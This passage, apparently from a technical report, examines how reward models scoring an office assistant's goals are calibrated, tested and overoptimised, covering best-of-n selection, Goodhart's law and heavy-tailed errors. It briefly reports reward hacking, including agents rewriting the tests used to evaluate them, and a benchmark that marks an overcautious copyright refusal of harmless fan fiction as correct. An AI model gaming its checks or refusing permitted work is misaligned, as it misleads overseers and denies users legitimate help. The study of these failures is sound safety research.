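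where n_b is the number of goals in bin b and n is the total. The result here is 0.07, so predictions are off by seven percentage points on average.

Researchers usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) does. These bins are too coarse for judging harm. In the earlier example of the office assistant, backing up the drive had a 0.001 chance of serious harm and deleting the duplicate files had a 0.040 chance. Both fall in the lowest bin, although the first is well under the limit of 0.01 and the second is four times the limit. Narrower bins require much more data. To show with 95% confidence that a group of goals does harm less than 1% of the time, a developer needs a sample of about 300 with no harmful ones.

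A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a scorer useful. If 10 goals in 10,000 are harmful and a scorer gives every goal a 0.001 chance of harm, its ECE is zero, but its scores don't separate the harmful goals from the safe ones. ECE also rises very little when a scorer fails on rare cases. A scorer that gave all 10,000 goals a zero chance of harm would have an ECE of only 0.001.

Averages can also hide opposite errors that cancel out. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecast that puts the chance of rain at 30% on two equally common kinds of day. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the forecast is right on average but wrong for both kinds. Similarly, a goal scorer could score meeting invitations too low and file deletions too high, and still have a perfect reliability curve.

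### Pairs and single goals

Most reward models learn from comparisons, so researchers often test calibration on comparisons too. Suppose a scorer gives two goals scores of 3.0 and 1.6 in one context, and two other goals −3.0 and −4.4 in another. If a score of zero means that people accept a goal half the time, they would accept the first two goals 95% and 83% of the time, and the other two 5% and 1% of the time. The scores differ by 1.4 in both contexts, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the higher-scoring goal an 80% chance of winning either comparison. If higher-scoring goals do win 80% of such comparisons, the scorer is perfectly calibrated on these pairs, but that result doesn't show that hardly anyone would accept either goal in the second context.

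Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee that a model correctly predicts which of three goals people are likely to put first. In one of Thies and colleagues' examples, people are equally likely to rank options A, B and C in any of the six orders, so each option comes first a third of the time. The model gives a probability of 1/3 to the order A, B, C, 1/3 to the reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four orders. Its prediction for every pair is 50–50, which is correct, but it gives B only a 1/6 chance of coming first, half the true figure. An assistant that picks one goal from several needs to know how likely each goal is to come first.

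Thies and colleagues also measured how well reward models predict which of four chatbot answers is right. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though not always. This link was strongest for questions about safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that quality is more a matter of degree in the first two areas, while one small slip can ruin a proof. These results are mildly encouraging for goal scorers, although picking the best of four answers is still a relative judgement.

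*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closer to testing absolute judgements, because it groups scores into bad, normal and good before comparing them with checked labels. The baseline language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, had an ECE of 26.72% on RewardBench. Training it to predict a probability for each rating level reduced this to 10.62%, and a further training method lowered it to 5.18%. An average error of five points is respectable for a chatbot, but it is several times too large for a decision that depends on whether the chance of harm is above or below 1%, unless the errors are much smaller at that end of the scale.

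In their survey of proactive assistants, Tang and colleagues ask for calibrated estimates of how much better it is to intervene than to stay silent, which are harder to produce than a calibrated chance of acceptance. Nobody can observe the difference between intervening and staying silent for a single decision, because the assistant does only one of them, so checking the estimates takes experiments or careful estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

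### Accuracy on unseen cases

Calibration concerns whether the probabilities are right on average, while accuracy on held-out cases shows how well the scorer separates good from bad. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent test of accuracy, uses 1,865 requests in six areas. About 70% of the requests came from real conversations that had not been released before, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. In most areas, each request comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the model has to give the right answer the highest score, so guessing would score 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

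The safety part has 450 requests, and the right answer to each one helps or declines as appropriate. Language models generated the answers, GPT-4o graded them against written criteria, and people checked every case. The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 88.1% and 96.9% on safety. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored highest on safety but averaged only 75.3% over all six areas. The model with the best average, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork scorer described earlier, scored 0.2 points lower on safety, a difference of about one request.

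The best model got about 14 of the 450 safety questions wrong, so a handful of bad labels could account for a good part of its errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the safety questions as doubtful. In one, a user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The answer marked correct is a refusal on copyright grounds, and one of the answers marked wrong is a harmless piece of fan fiction.

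Scores in the nineties also depend on training for safety questions. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tested a method that learns written criteria. The method scored 72.4% on safety, compared with 96.7% for Skywork, and the paper attributes the gap to Skywork's dedicated safety data. On precise instructions, the method scored 81.9%, compared with Skywork's 64.1%, which reverses the older result in which a scalar model beat rubric-based judges at checking instructions.

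A model can lose its ability to judge safety when it is retrained. *VERA* (2026) reports that when researchers updated an 8-billion-parameter judge on new data that included no safety objective, its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 fell from 81.43% to 50.36%. A 14-billion-parameter version fell from 81.09% to 57.29%. A company that retrained its goal scorer on a month of feedback about meetings and reminders could do the same damage without noticing, because the scorer would improve on everything the new feedback covered. The safety tests, and any calibration based on them, need to be repeated after every update.

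Accuracy is much lower on other safety data. In *RM-OPD* (2026), six language models and reward models with about 7 billion parameters picked the preferred answer on PKU-SafeRLHF between 57% and 68% of the time. Part of the shortfall probably arises because people disagree about safety, as annotators often did in the similar data that Dai and colleagues collected. No scorer can reliably predict a choice that people make inconsistently, and a calibrated one would give many of these pairs a probability not far above 50%. Accuracy also varies widely between reward models on the same material. In *DualEval* (2026), one model correctly predicted which answer real users preferred on 74.2% of 376 general requests and another on 59.6%, even though the test left out every case without a clear winner.

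"96.9% on safety" describes performance on a particular set of requests, with the harmful and harmless answers side by side. It doesn't give the share of harmful goals that would pass a fixed threshold when scored one at a time.

### The same goal in different words

The scorer receives each goal as text, and the same goal can be worded in different ways. "Delete the duplicate files in the shared folder" and "free up space by clearing redundant copies from the shared folder" describe the same task, so an ideal scorer would give them the same score.

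Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested reward models by altering questions from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. Some alterations are artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text. Others resemble what happens in practice, including typing errors, paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back. The leading reward models all lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. Swapping the format of the final answers to mathematics problems cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The classifier model that led on the original questions lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

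Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward model to compare ordinary training with a remedy. On safety questions, the ordinarily trained model was right 84.6% of the time on the original wording and 75.3% after the alterations. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 11.8 points, compared with 5 to 7 points in the other three areas. Safety was the only area in which paraphrases lowered accuracy more than the other alterations did on average, even though paraphrasing seems a very mild change. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have shifted the meaning a little, but Wu and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and found them reasonable.

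Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss whenever a text and its paraphrase receive different scores:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here r is the model's score for answer y to request x, s is the human rating, ỹ is a paraphrase of the answer, and α sets how much consistency matters. On safety questions, the penalty reduced the drop caused by paraphrasing from 11.8 points to 3.9. But accuracy on the original wording fell to 78.9%, and accuracy on the altered questions was 73.1%, slightly below the ordinary model's 75.3%. In the other three areas, the new model was more accurate than the ordinary one on the altered questions. Wu and colleagues think safety was the exception because the training data had no cases specifically about it.

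For goal scorers, changes in the score matter as well as changes in the ranking. Some alterations in *reWordBench* left the ranking almost intact but moved the scores a lot. If a scorer gave one wording of the deletion 0.04 and another 0.008, a limit of 0.01 would block the first and allow the second. A developer can easily reduce this risk by having a language model reword each goal several times, scoring every version and applying the limit to the highest estimate of harm. A wide spread between versions also shows that the estimate is unreliable. The rewordings need to be checked for lost meaning, because "tidy the shared folder" is shorter and friendlier than the original but no longer mentions that files will disappear.

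### When harmful goals are rare

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 proposals are harmful, and that a scorer flags 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 9.5 of the harmful goals on average, and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Of roughly 509 flags, under 2% are for harmful goals:

P(harmful | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

A person who spends a minute on each flag would need eight and a half hours to find nine or ten harmful goals, and would probably stop paying attention long before the end. The model would also miss one harmful goal in twenty, which is one missed goal per 20,000 proposals.

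If the scorer caught all ten harmful goals, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 16%, with about 59 goals flagged. The lack of a flag is informative even with the original scorer, because an unflagged goal has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being harmful, down from 1 in 1,000 before scoring.

A scorer that is calibrated on its test set can be badly miscalibrated in use if harmful goals are much rarer there. Developers deliberately collect dangerous examples, so a typical training set might be half harmful and half harmless. On a test set with the same mix, goals scored as 95% likely to be harmful may turn out to be harmful 95% of the time. In an office where only one proposal in a thousand is harmful, about 1.9% of proposals with that score would be harmful. The scorer still separates harmful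 goals from harmless ones as well as before, but its 95% is about 50 times too high.

A developer who knows both rates can correct for this. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which for 95% is 2.94. Harmful and harmless goals were equally common in training, so the log-odds of harm there were zero. In the office, they are −6.91. Adding this to 2.94 gives −3.96 (using unrounded values), which converts back to 1.9%. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless goals in the office each look like those in the training set, and that only the mix has changed. It also requires an estimate of how often the generator proposes harmful goals, and a small team may never have seen enough cases to make one.

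### Rescaling the scores

When a scorer is consistently overconfident, developers can often correct it with one number. *Temperature scaling* divides every score, or every difference between scores, by a constant T before turning it into a probability. Without scaling, a difference of 1.5 gives an 82% probability that people will choose the higher-scoring goal. If they choose it only 70% of the time in such cases, a T of about 1.8 lowers the prediction to match. In practice, developers choose the T that fits best over all the held-out cases.

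*Platt scaling* also adds a constant:

confidence = σ(a × score difference + b)

*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations with chatbots, applied this formula to pairs of answers. The researchers fitted a and b on half of one benchmark and measured an ECE under 3% on the other half. This is a good result, and it shows that the method needs little data. But because both halves came from the same benchmark, the test doesn't show whether the same a and b would work on different requests.

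For single goals, a developer would apply the formula to each goal's score and fit it to accept-or-reject labels. The constant b then supplies a zero point. This only partly fixes a scorer trained on comparisons, because its scores can be shifted by a different arbitrary constant in each context, and a single b can't correct all of them. If the scores for goals about invoices are all two points too high and those for goals about the shared folder are all two points too low, the best b falls between the values the two groups need and is wrong for both.

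Rescaling with a positive multiplier never changes the order of the scores, so a scorer that ranks a harmful goal as safer than a harmless one will still do so afterwards. The rescaling is also fitted to the scorer's past errors. A scorer that was slightly overconfident about calendar tasks may be severely overconfident the first time the assistant proposes moving money, and a temperature fitted to calendar tasks will correct only the slight error.

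### Estimating uncertainty

Another approach is to estimate how uncertain each goal's score is. A developer can train several scorers, called an *ensemble*, from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, and compare their scores. If three scorers give 20%, 55% and 90% as the chance that people accept the deletion, the average of 55% deserves little trust. Reddy and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to decide which imaginary situations to show people, and a system could also use it to decide when to refer a goal to a person.

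An ensemble tends to underestimate uncertainty in the cases that matter most, because its members usually start from the same language model and learn from the same annotators. If no annotator ever saw a goal involving medical records, the members may all extrapolate in the same direction and agree on a wrong answer. Disagreement is therefore good evidence of a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that there isn't one. Ensembles are also used to defend against generators that exploit a scorer's errors.

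Uncertainty about what people think differs from disagreement among the people themselves. With enough data, every model in an ensemble could correctly predict that eight people in ten would approve of sending John's team the draft figures. The models' predictions would then be identical, even though two people in ten would object. A scorer has to output a distribution of opinions to represent those objections.

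Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, built a scorer that can give the same answer a range of scores. A language model first turns the request and the answer into a list of numbers. A small second network then starts from random noise and, guided by those numbers, removes the noise in ten steps until a reward is left. Image generators turn noise into pictures in the same way. Each run starts from different noise and can end at a different reward, so 32 runs give a spread of 32 scores.

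The spread can take any shape, whereas some earlier models produced a single bell curve. For the draft figures, where annotators split eight to two, a bell curve with the right average and spread would peak at −3.2, a value nobody held. Wang and colleagues found that such splits are common. In one dataset, several people rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Their ratings differed by at least two points for 43.49% of answers, and 24.34% received both low and high ratings. People agreed far more about harm in a second dataset, where judgements of harmlessness were fully consistent for 87.11% of examples, possibly because most everyday requests produce two harmless answers.

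The model's distribution of scores partly matched these divisions. It had several peaks for 63.2% of answers that received both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of answers on which people roughly agreed. A developer who saw several peaks would have some reason to suspect disagreement, but could easily be wrong.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the spread could identify the model's mistakes. They removed the 30% of pairs on which the model was least certain and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose from 80.80% to 88.11% for helpfulness and from 73.97% to 78.52% for harmlessness, but most of the mistakes about harm remained. In every 100 harmlessness pairs, the model got 26 wrong. If the 30 least certain pairs went to a person, the model would still get 15 of the other 70 wrong, compared with 18 if the 30 were chosen at random. For helpfulness, the same procedure cuts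 the mistakes from 19 to 8. The model's uncertainty was thus a poorer guide to its errors about harmlessness than to its errors about helpfulness.

When the system can't refer anything, it can rank options by their average score minus a multiple of the spread, much as Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked by the low end of a range. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations, and their method picked the most harmless of three answers 62.79% of the time, up from 62.49%, a gain too small to matter in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues saw a much larger effect, but they had trained on a mixture of two opposed questions, which makes the low end of the range more informative.

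### Conformal prediction

Ren and colleagues' rule for the robot with two bowls is an application of *conformal prediction*, which turns scores of any quality into decisions with a known error rate. A developer could apply it to goals by collecting 199 that people have judged harmful, having the scorer rate each for harm, and sorting the ratings. The system would then flag any new goal rated at or above the tenth-lowest of these ratings. If the next harmful goal comes from the same source as the 199, its rating is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 positions in the sorted list. Only ten of those positions are below the threshold, so the system will fail to flag the goal at most 5% of the time.

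In general, for a miss rate of α and n harmful examples, the threshold goes at position α × (n + 1), rounded down. A 1% miss rate requires at least 99 examples, and a 0.1% miss rate requires at least 999. As with the robot, the guarantee holds even for a poor scorer, but here a poor scorer causes more false alarms, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The guarantee depends on the cases being *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of the new goal and the practice goals is equally likely. A new group of users or access to a new tool can break this assumption as easily as an update to the generator. The assumption can also fail from the start because of how the practice examples were made. If a language model invented the 199 harmful goals, the 5% applies to goals that a language model would invent when asked for harmful ones, which are probably more blatant than the harmful goals an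 office assistant proposes during ordinary work.

Collecting real examples would solve this, but when one proposal in a thousand is harmful, people would have to read about 199,000 proposals to find 199 harmful ones. Reading only the flagged proposals would be far quicker, because the scorer in the example above would flag about 10,700. But the practice set would then contain none of the harmful goals that the scorer misses, so the threshold would look safer than it is.

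## What happens when goals are selected or generated to score well?

A scorer can be right on average about the goals an assistant proposes and still be badly wrong about the ones it pursues, because the assistant pursues the goals with the highest scores. A goal can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. Choosing the highest-scoring goal favours both kinds, and the more candidates the assistant compares, the more the scorer is likely to have overrated the chosen one. Training the generator to produce high-scoring goals has the same effect, and the effect can be much stronger.

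### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an assistant's candidate goals all have a true value of zero. The scorer's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so its score for any single goal is unbiased. But the highest score averages 1.16 among five goals, 1.87 among 20, and 2.51 among 100, so the winning goal looks much better than it is. Rewordings of a goal count as extra candidates because the scorer's errors change with the wording.

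*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. The paper studied decision analysts, who estimate the value of several alternatives and choose the one with the highest estimate. With three equally good alternatives and errors like those above, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart, to 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. These last two figures come from a correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which had originally given 0.22 for a separation of one.

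When all the candidates are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the assistant chooses. But the inflated score does harm when the assistant compares it with a fixed standard, such as a score of zero for doing nothing. Suppose every candidate is slightly worse than doing nothing, with a true value of −1. Each has a 16% chance of scoring above zero, which would make it seem worth pursuing. The chance that at least one does is 58% with five candidates and 97% with 20.

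A limit on harm has a similar weakness. Suppose ten of 100 candidates are harmful, and the scorer passes all the harmless ones and wrongly passes one harmful goal in ten. If the assistant picked at random from the goals that pass, it would pick a harmful one about 1% of the time. But drastic actions often promise large benefits. If the assistant picks the passing goal with the largest benefit, and the harmful goals all rank above the harmless ones, it picks a harmful goal whenever at least one passes. With the same miss rate, that happens 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

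### Shrinking the scores

The remedy in Smith and Winkler's paper is Bayesian. It treats a score as evidence and combines it with what was already known about goals of that kind, which pulls extreme scores towards the average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that applies when true values and errors both follow bell curves and are independent. If errors average zero, it is

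expected true value = μ + (score − μ) × V / (V + E)

where μ is the average true value, V is the variance of true values and E is the variance of the errors. If V and E are both 1 and μ is zero, the assistant should halve every score. The best of 100 candidates will then score 3.55 on average and have a true value of 1.77, so halving gives the right answer.

Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, and shrinkage changes it only when the scorer is less reliable about some goals than others. Suppose a meeting invitation scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25, while deleting a shared folder scores 2.5 with an error variance of 3. With V still at 1, the invitation keeps four fifths of its score and ends at 1.6. The deletion keeps a quarter and ends at about 0.6, so it now ranks below the invitation.

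To do this, a developer has to estimate the variances. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates them from many options together, and according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and another published a year later both used it. Companies that test changes to their websites face the same problem, because they often use one experiment both to choose a change and to measure its effect. Mudd and colleagues (2025) point out that the resulting bias grows with the noise and is worse when the true effect is small. Their method shrinks each experiment's result by its own amount and depends less on the analyst's initial assumptions. A goal scorer needs a similar method, since its errors are probably much smaller for calendar tasks than for deletions.

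Under the bell-curve formula, a higher score always means a higher expected value, so choosing the top-scoring goal is never a mistake, though its true value may be lower than its score. If the errors follow a different pattern, choosing that goal can be a mistake.

### A rare proposal with a high score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which the table presents as an office assistant's proposals. The score is 0.6 times the true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which the scorer learned to reward but which doesn't make a goal acceptable.

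| Proposal | How often the generator proposes it | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a meeting | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Send an invoice reminder | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Clear out a folder | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In an ordinary test on random pairs of different proposals, this scorer would pick the more acceptable one 92% of the time, because the clear-out rarely comes up. But it gives its highest score to the clear-out, which is the least acceptable proposal.

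Gans uses the example to show what happens when developers train a generator on such scores. The same numbers also work for best-of-n selection, in which the system draws n proposals and keeps the one with the highest score. The clear-out wins if it appears at all, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The reminder wins only if all n proposals are reminders, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. The meeting wins the rest of the time. The expected acceptability of the winner is therefore

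0.4 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) + 0.9 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ

For n = 10, 0.98ⁿ is 0.817 and 0.49ⁿ is 0.0008. The three terms are 0.073, 0.735 and 0.0005, which add up to 0.81.

| n | Chance that the clear-out wins | Winner's average score | Winner's expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

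Selection helps at first because it replaces reminders with meetings. Acceptability peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 onward, picking a proposal at random would work better. The average score keeps rising as n increases, so a developer who watched only the scores would see steady improvement. The clear-out scores only 0.02 higher than the meeting, but best-of-n picks the highest-scoring proposal however small its lead.

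### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that divides the law into four effects with different causes.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. The measure equals the true value plus noise, so selecting for a high measure partly selects for noise. *Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches cases unlike the scorer's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the scorer will keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

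*Causal* Goodhart happens when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the system that produces the outputs manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for that, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Their warning matters more now that agents can rewrite the software tests used to evaluate them, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists among the ways models get unearned rewards.

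The remedy depends on why a score is wrong. Shrinkage corrects regressional errors, but it would not help with the clear-out, which would still rank first if the assistant halved every score. The clear-out's score is wrong because the scorer rewards the wrong thing, and only better information about that kind of goal can correct it.

### How the true value rises and falls

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect carefully for language models. Measuring it with people would have taken too many judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then selected chatbot answers that a small model scored highly, or trained the chatbot to produce such answers, and scored the results with the gold model.

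They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which expresses how far a system's outputs have moved from those of the original generator. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which gives 3.6 for n = 100. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

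best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain over the original generator. The coefficient α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how fast the scorer's errors offset that rise. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, and it still held.

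Larger reward models had a lower β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Two generators, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between predicted and actual scores. This is mildly reassuring, since a stronger generator might have exploited the scorer more. But the comparison covers only two sizes of a 2022 model, and none of these results measure how the gold model differs from human judgement.

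Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a chatbot directly on human comparisons, without building a separate reward model first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when the gold score is replaced with the chatbot's win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length, a known weakness, changed the results but didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

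The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues also describes a theoretical result that, for a broad class of methods that choose among outputs without training, improvement followed by decline is inevitable. It also reports that judges that reason in writing before giving a score did better on validation tests than judges that answer immediately, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when developers optimised against them. A developer choosing between two goal scorers should therefore compare people's opinions of the goals each one selects, as well as the scorers' accuracy on a fixed test.

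Whether expected true value eventually falls as the score rises depends on how the scoring errors are distributed and whether they are related to the goal's true value. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of true value, expected true value keeps rising with the score, as the shrinkage formula shows. The survey's claim that decline is a "structural guarantee" whenever developers optimise a simplified objective is therefore too strong.

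### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gain depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain over the original generator is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true values, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given request. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the ceiling. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling, and the scorer's errors may lower the actual result.

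For a goal scorer, M should be the number of comparisons about the relevant kind of goal. Suppose a company has 1,000 such comparisons, and 1% of the goals in them are relevant to the current context. Then pM is 10, and the logarithm is about 3.0. Best-of-n selection reaches that divergence at n = 56, so on this model comparing more than 56 candidates has no benefit. This figure is only a rough guide, because the model assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside them, whereas a real scorer generalises from one goal to similar ones.

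The researchers tested the rule on chatbot answers, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and training scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gain each scorer could produce. The gain grew very slowly, tracking √log M, which rose by only 40% over this 500-fold increase in data.

For the smallest scorer, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for sharply diminishing returns than for this exact curve. The gain still grew slowly when random noise changed a third of the labels. No people labelled the data. Aouad and colleagues selected from fixed pools of answers without training a generator, so the results apply most directly to an assistant that chooses among proposals.

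### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare. They are far more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, where the chance of an error exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows. This difference matters little for a typical goal but a great deal for the highest-scoring one.

Suppose true values and ordinary scoring errors follow bell curves with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A goal that scores 10 then has an expected true value of 5. But suppose the scorer also mistakenly adds 10 points to one goal in 1,000. A score of 10 is then tens of millions of times more likely to come from this mistake than from an excellent goal, so the expected true value is about zero. If the errors have a heavy tail, there are always rarer and larger ones, so selecting for higher scores never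 rules them all out.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the expected true value of the selected options falls back to the average for all options as the minimum score for selection rises. If errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit. "Catastrophic" here means only that the optimisation achieved nothing. For an assistant, the outcome could be worse if the goals with the largest errors also tend to be harmful.

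The usual safeguard in training, a penalty on divergence from the original generator, also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one proposal in a million has an error above 1,000. A generator that produces such proposals 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10 with a divergence of only about 0.08. If one proposal in ten billion has an error above 100,000, producing those 0.01% of the time gives the same increase with a divergence of about 0.001. If errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average score by 10 through errors alone would require a divergence of 50.

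Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly followed a rough bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing that would be useful to a generator. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35, the same as picking the best of 1.7 million answers, and would have raised the average score by only about 0.02. They conclude that current reward models probably have light-tailed errors but that future ones may not. Two models from 2024 are a small sample, and neither was scoring goals.

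Kwa and colleagues note that an upper limit on scores prevents this failure, because no error can then be enormous. A scorer that outputs a probability of acceptance has such a limit built in. But best-of-n can still choose a bad goal when scores are limited. It chose the clear-out even though Gans's scores all lie between 0 and 1.

### Choosing proposals and training the generator

An assistant that chooses among n proposals can make any goal at most n times as likely as it is in a single proposal. If the generator produces a particular harmful goal once in a billion proposals, an assistant that picks the best of 100 will pursue it at most once in ten million choices. Training the generator has no such limit, because each update starts from the generator that the previous update produced, so a proposal that was once extremely rare can become the usual one.

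This difference appeared in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Under best-of-n selection, divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so doubling the number of candidates adds very little. Under reinforcement learning, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. For the same increase in the scorer's own score, however, the two methods gave similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Training is therefore dangerous mainly because it can go so far, and because a developer can easily pass the peak without noticing.

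Training a generator for one set of priorities also makes it harder to switch to another. Gans compares such a generator with a system that keeps a varied generator and applies priorities when it chooses among proposals. If an office starts to care more about privacy, the second system can use a new scorer on the same proposals, but the trained generator may hardly ever produce the proposals that the new scorer would prefer. Gans calls this loss a "capability tax" and proves that it always appears under strong enough training if the old and new priorities favour different options.

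Choosing also takes time, since the assistant must generate and score many proposals each time. Gans accepts that training can be the better option when there is time for only a few. For an office assistant that makes a handful of suggestions an hour, this seems a weak reason to train, and the limit set by n is worth the extra time.

### Limits on divergence

The standard defence in training is to maximise the score minus λ times the divergence, where λ is a weight set by the developer. In Gans's example, this makes the probability of each proposal proportional to its original probability times exp(score/λ). When λ is 0.04, expected acceptability is 0.86, higher than best-of-n ever reaches, because the method takes the size of a lead into account and the clear-out's lead of 0.02 is too small to make up for its rarity. Acceptability falls to 0.55 when λ is 0.005, and to 0.40 as λ approaches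 zero.

The defence therefore works if somebody sets λ well, but nobody can work out the right value from the scores. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty on divergence had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the scorer's own score but left the gold score unchanged. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. On this evidence, limiting divergence reduces the damage a scorer's errors can do but doesn't make optimisation against the scorer more efficient.

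An assistant that only chooses among candidate goals can limit divergence by keeping their number, n, small. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests raising the limit in line with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A developer would do better to have people judge the winning goals at several values of n and stop raising n when their approval starts to fall.

### Ensembles and pessimism

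Averaging several scorers cancels out errors that they don't share. If each of five scorers has an error variance of 1 and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ) / 5

If five scorers have independent, normally distributed errors with variance 1, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to 0.2. The best-scoring of 100 equally good goals is then overrated by 1.12 on average, compared with 2.51 for a single scorer. This excess rises to 1.94 if the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 2.30 if the correlation is 0.8. Adding more scorers doesn't help much once most of the remaining error is shared. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would leave an excess of 1.77.

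Two chatbot experiments cited by Aouad and colleagues support a modest version of this defence. Coste and colleagues (2024) conclude that ensembles of reward models help to reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The remaining failures are consistent with errors that the models in an ensemble share.

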